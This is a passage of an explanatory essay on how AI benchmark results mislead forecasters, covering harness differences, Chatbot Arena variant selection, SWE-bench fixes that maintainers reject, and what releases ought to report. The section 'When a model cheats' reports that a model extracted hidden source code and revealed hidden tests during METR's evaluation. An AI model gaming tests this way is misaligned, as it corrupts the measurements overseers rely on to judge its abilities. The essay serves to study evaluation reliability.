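To measure progress, though, a forecaster has to hold the harness fixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and acknowledged that The Next Web's own launch coverage had done the same. Those scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, an improvement of 55 points rather than 92.

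### When a model cheats

The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed the hidden tests.

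METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimate is so sensitive because it depends mostly on the longest tasks, and METR has few of those. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of these tasks with no data. None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives it credit for a different skill.

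The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, or 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

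### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site calculates the models' scores from these votes. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between the two.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. They identified 27 variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. This is best-of-*n* selection applied to a benchmark. Even if every vote is genuine, each variant's score includes some random error, so the highest score tends to belong to a variant that was lucky.

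An experiment on the site suggests how large that error can be. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a 95% interval of roughly 21 points either way, implying a standard deviation of about 11 points. If errors are normally distributed, the best of 27 scores is on average about 2.0 standard deviations too high, so a company that submitted 27 identical models and published the best score could expect it to be inflated by about 22 points. A model with a 22-point lead wins only 53% of the votes, but a lead of that size can still change the ranking. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

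*The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about how much private testing helps, giving a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain fades as new votes come in. LMArena has a reputation to protect, and most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Still, the two sides' figures for pure luck are not far apart once the number of votes is taken into account, since more votes mean smaller errors.

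Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for choosing a variant that is good at winning votes. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap may be real. Releasing the higher-scoring version improves a company's product by the Arena's standard, but may not improve it by any other. When Singh and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of Arena data, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the live site.

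### Passing the tests without doing the job

A test has weak validity if its score doesn't measure the intended ability. Programs that score generated images have this problem when their scores barely agree with people's judgments. In programming, people usually assume that a project would want code that passes the tests.

In an earlier study, METR (2026) checked this by asking software project maintainers to review fixes from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All the fixes had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes, so that METR could measure how strict they were with code the projects had already accepted.

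METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected every fix that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests this is too harsh, because many of the tests reject working code. The study therefore shows how much the benchmark overstates ability, but not how much it understates ability. Acceptance by maintainers is the more relevant measure for forecasting when AI will replace programmers, since an employer gains little from code that someone has to rewrite.

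### When a demonstration came first

Before OpenAI found the problem with the ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen and beaten a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its training data ended. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that the same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so they examined its attempts and found that the harness had been discarding its reasoning. The demonstrations had no published failure rate, and the games differ a lot from ARC's puzzles, but they correctly suggested that the benchmark was failing to detect an ability.

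Demonstrations also came first in 2022. DALL-E 2's gallery appeared four months before Conwell and Ullman's count of the model's failures, and PaLM's joke explanations came before Hessel and colleagues' 2023 benchmark. Benchmarks take time to build, and researchers often build them to study abilities that a model already appears to have. A forecaster who ignored every demonstration would learn of some abilities months late.

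The opposite also happened that year, when scores on two existing benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, beat the forecasts. Demonstrations have the advantage mainly when an ability is too new to have a test, or when the existing test elicits it badly.

### What a release should report

Existing proposals and practices cover most of what a forecaster needs, but they are scattered across organisations. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish the score of every variant a company submits, with no option to withdraw one, and to limit private testing to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena planned a more modest change. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, LMArena has also kept a public log of changes to its methods.

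Epoch publishes the full FrontierMath prompt, the limit of one million tokens per problem and a list of corrections. It also discloses OpenAI's role in the benchmark. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but said the review did not change its conclusions. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, with costs, but its Astra results have no confidence intervals.

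| What to report | What it tells a forecaster | Example from practice or a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | How surprising a success is | Epoch's 192 attempts with Astra on Erdős problems |
| Selection rule | Whether a result was the first, a random one or the best | Singh and colleagues' ban on withdrawing scores |
| Failure rate | Whether success is routine or rare | DeepMind's 9 solutions to 353 problems |
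| Confidence interval | How far chance could have moved the score | METR's 5 to 40 hours |
| Results per item | Whether the same tasks always fail | Epoch's success counts for each Erdős problem |
| Harness | Whether two scores are comparable | ARC Prize's two labelled columns |
| Cost | Who could afford to repeat the result | ARC Prize's dollar figure for each run |

The confidence interval is the easiest of these to add, because anyone can calculate it from the number of attempts and successes. Suppose a developer reports that an image generator succeeded in 22 of 100 attempts, about the rate that judges found for DALL-E 2. With *p* = 0.22, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives

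[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.239 ± 0.083) / 1.038

or about 15% to 31%. A forecaster can rule out a generator that succeeds half the time but can't distinguish one that succeeds on one attempt in six from one that succeeds on three in ten. With 220 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 19.5% and 24.7%.

The formula assumes that the developer fixed the number of attempts beforehand and that the attempts are independent. Pictures from the same prompt usually aren't independent. Treating Conwell and Ullman's 1,350 pictures as independent would give an interval of about 20% to 24.5%. The interval they published, 18.3% to 26.6%, is almost twice as wide, probably because they had only 75 prompts. Readers can check for this problem only if the developer publishes the results for each prompt.
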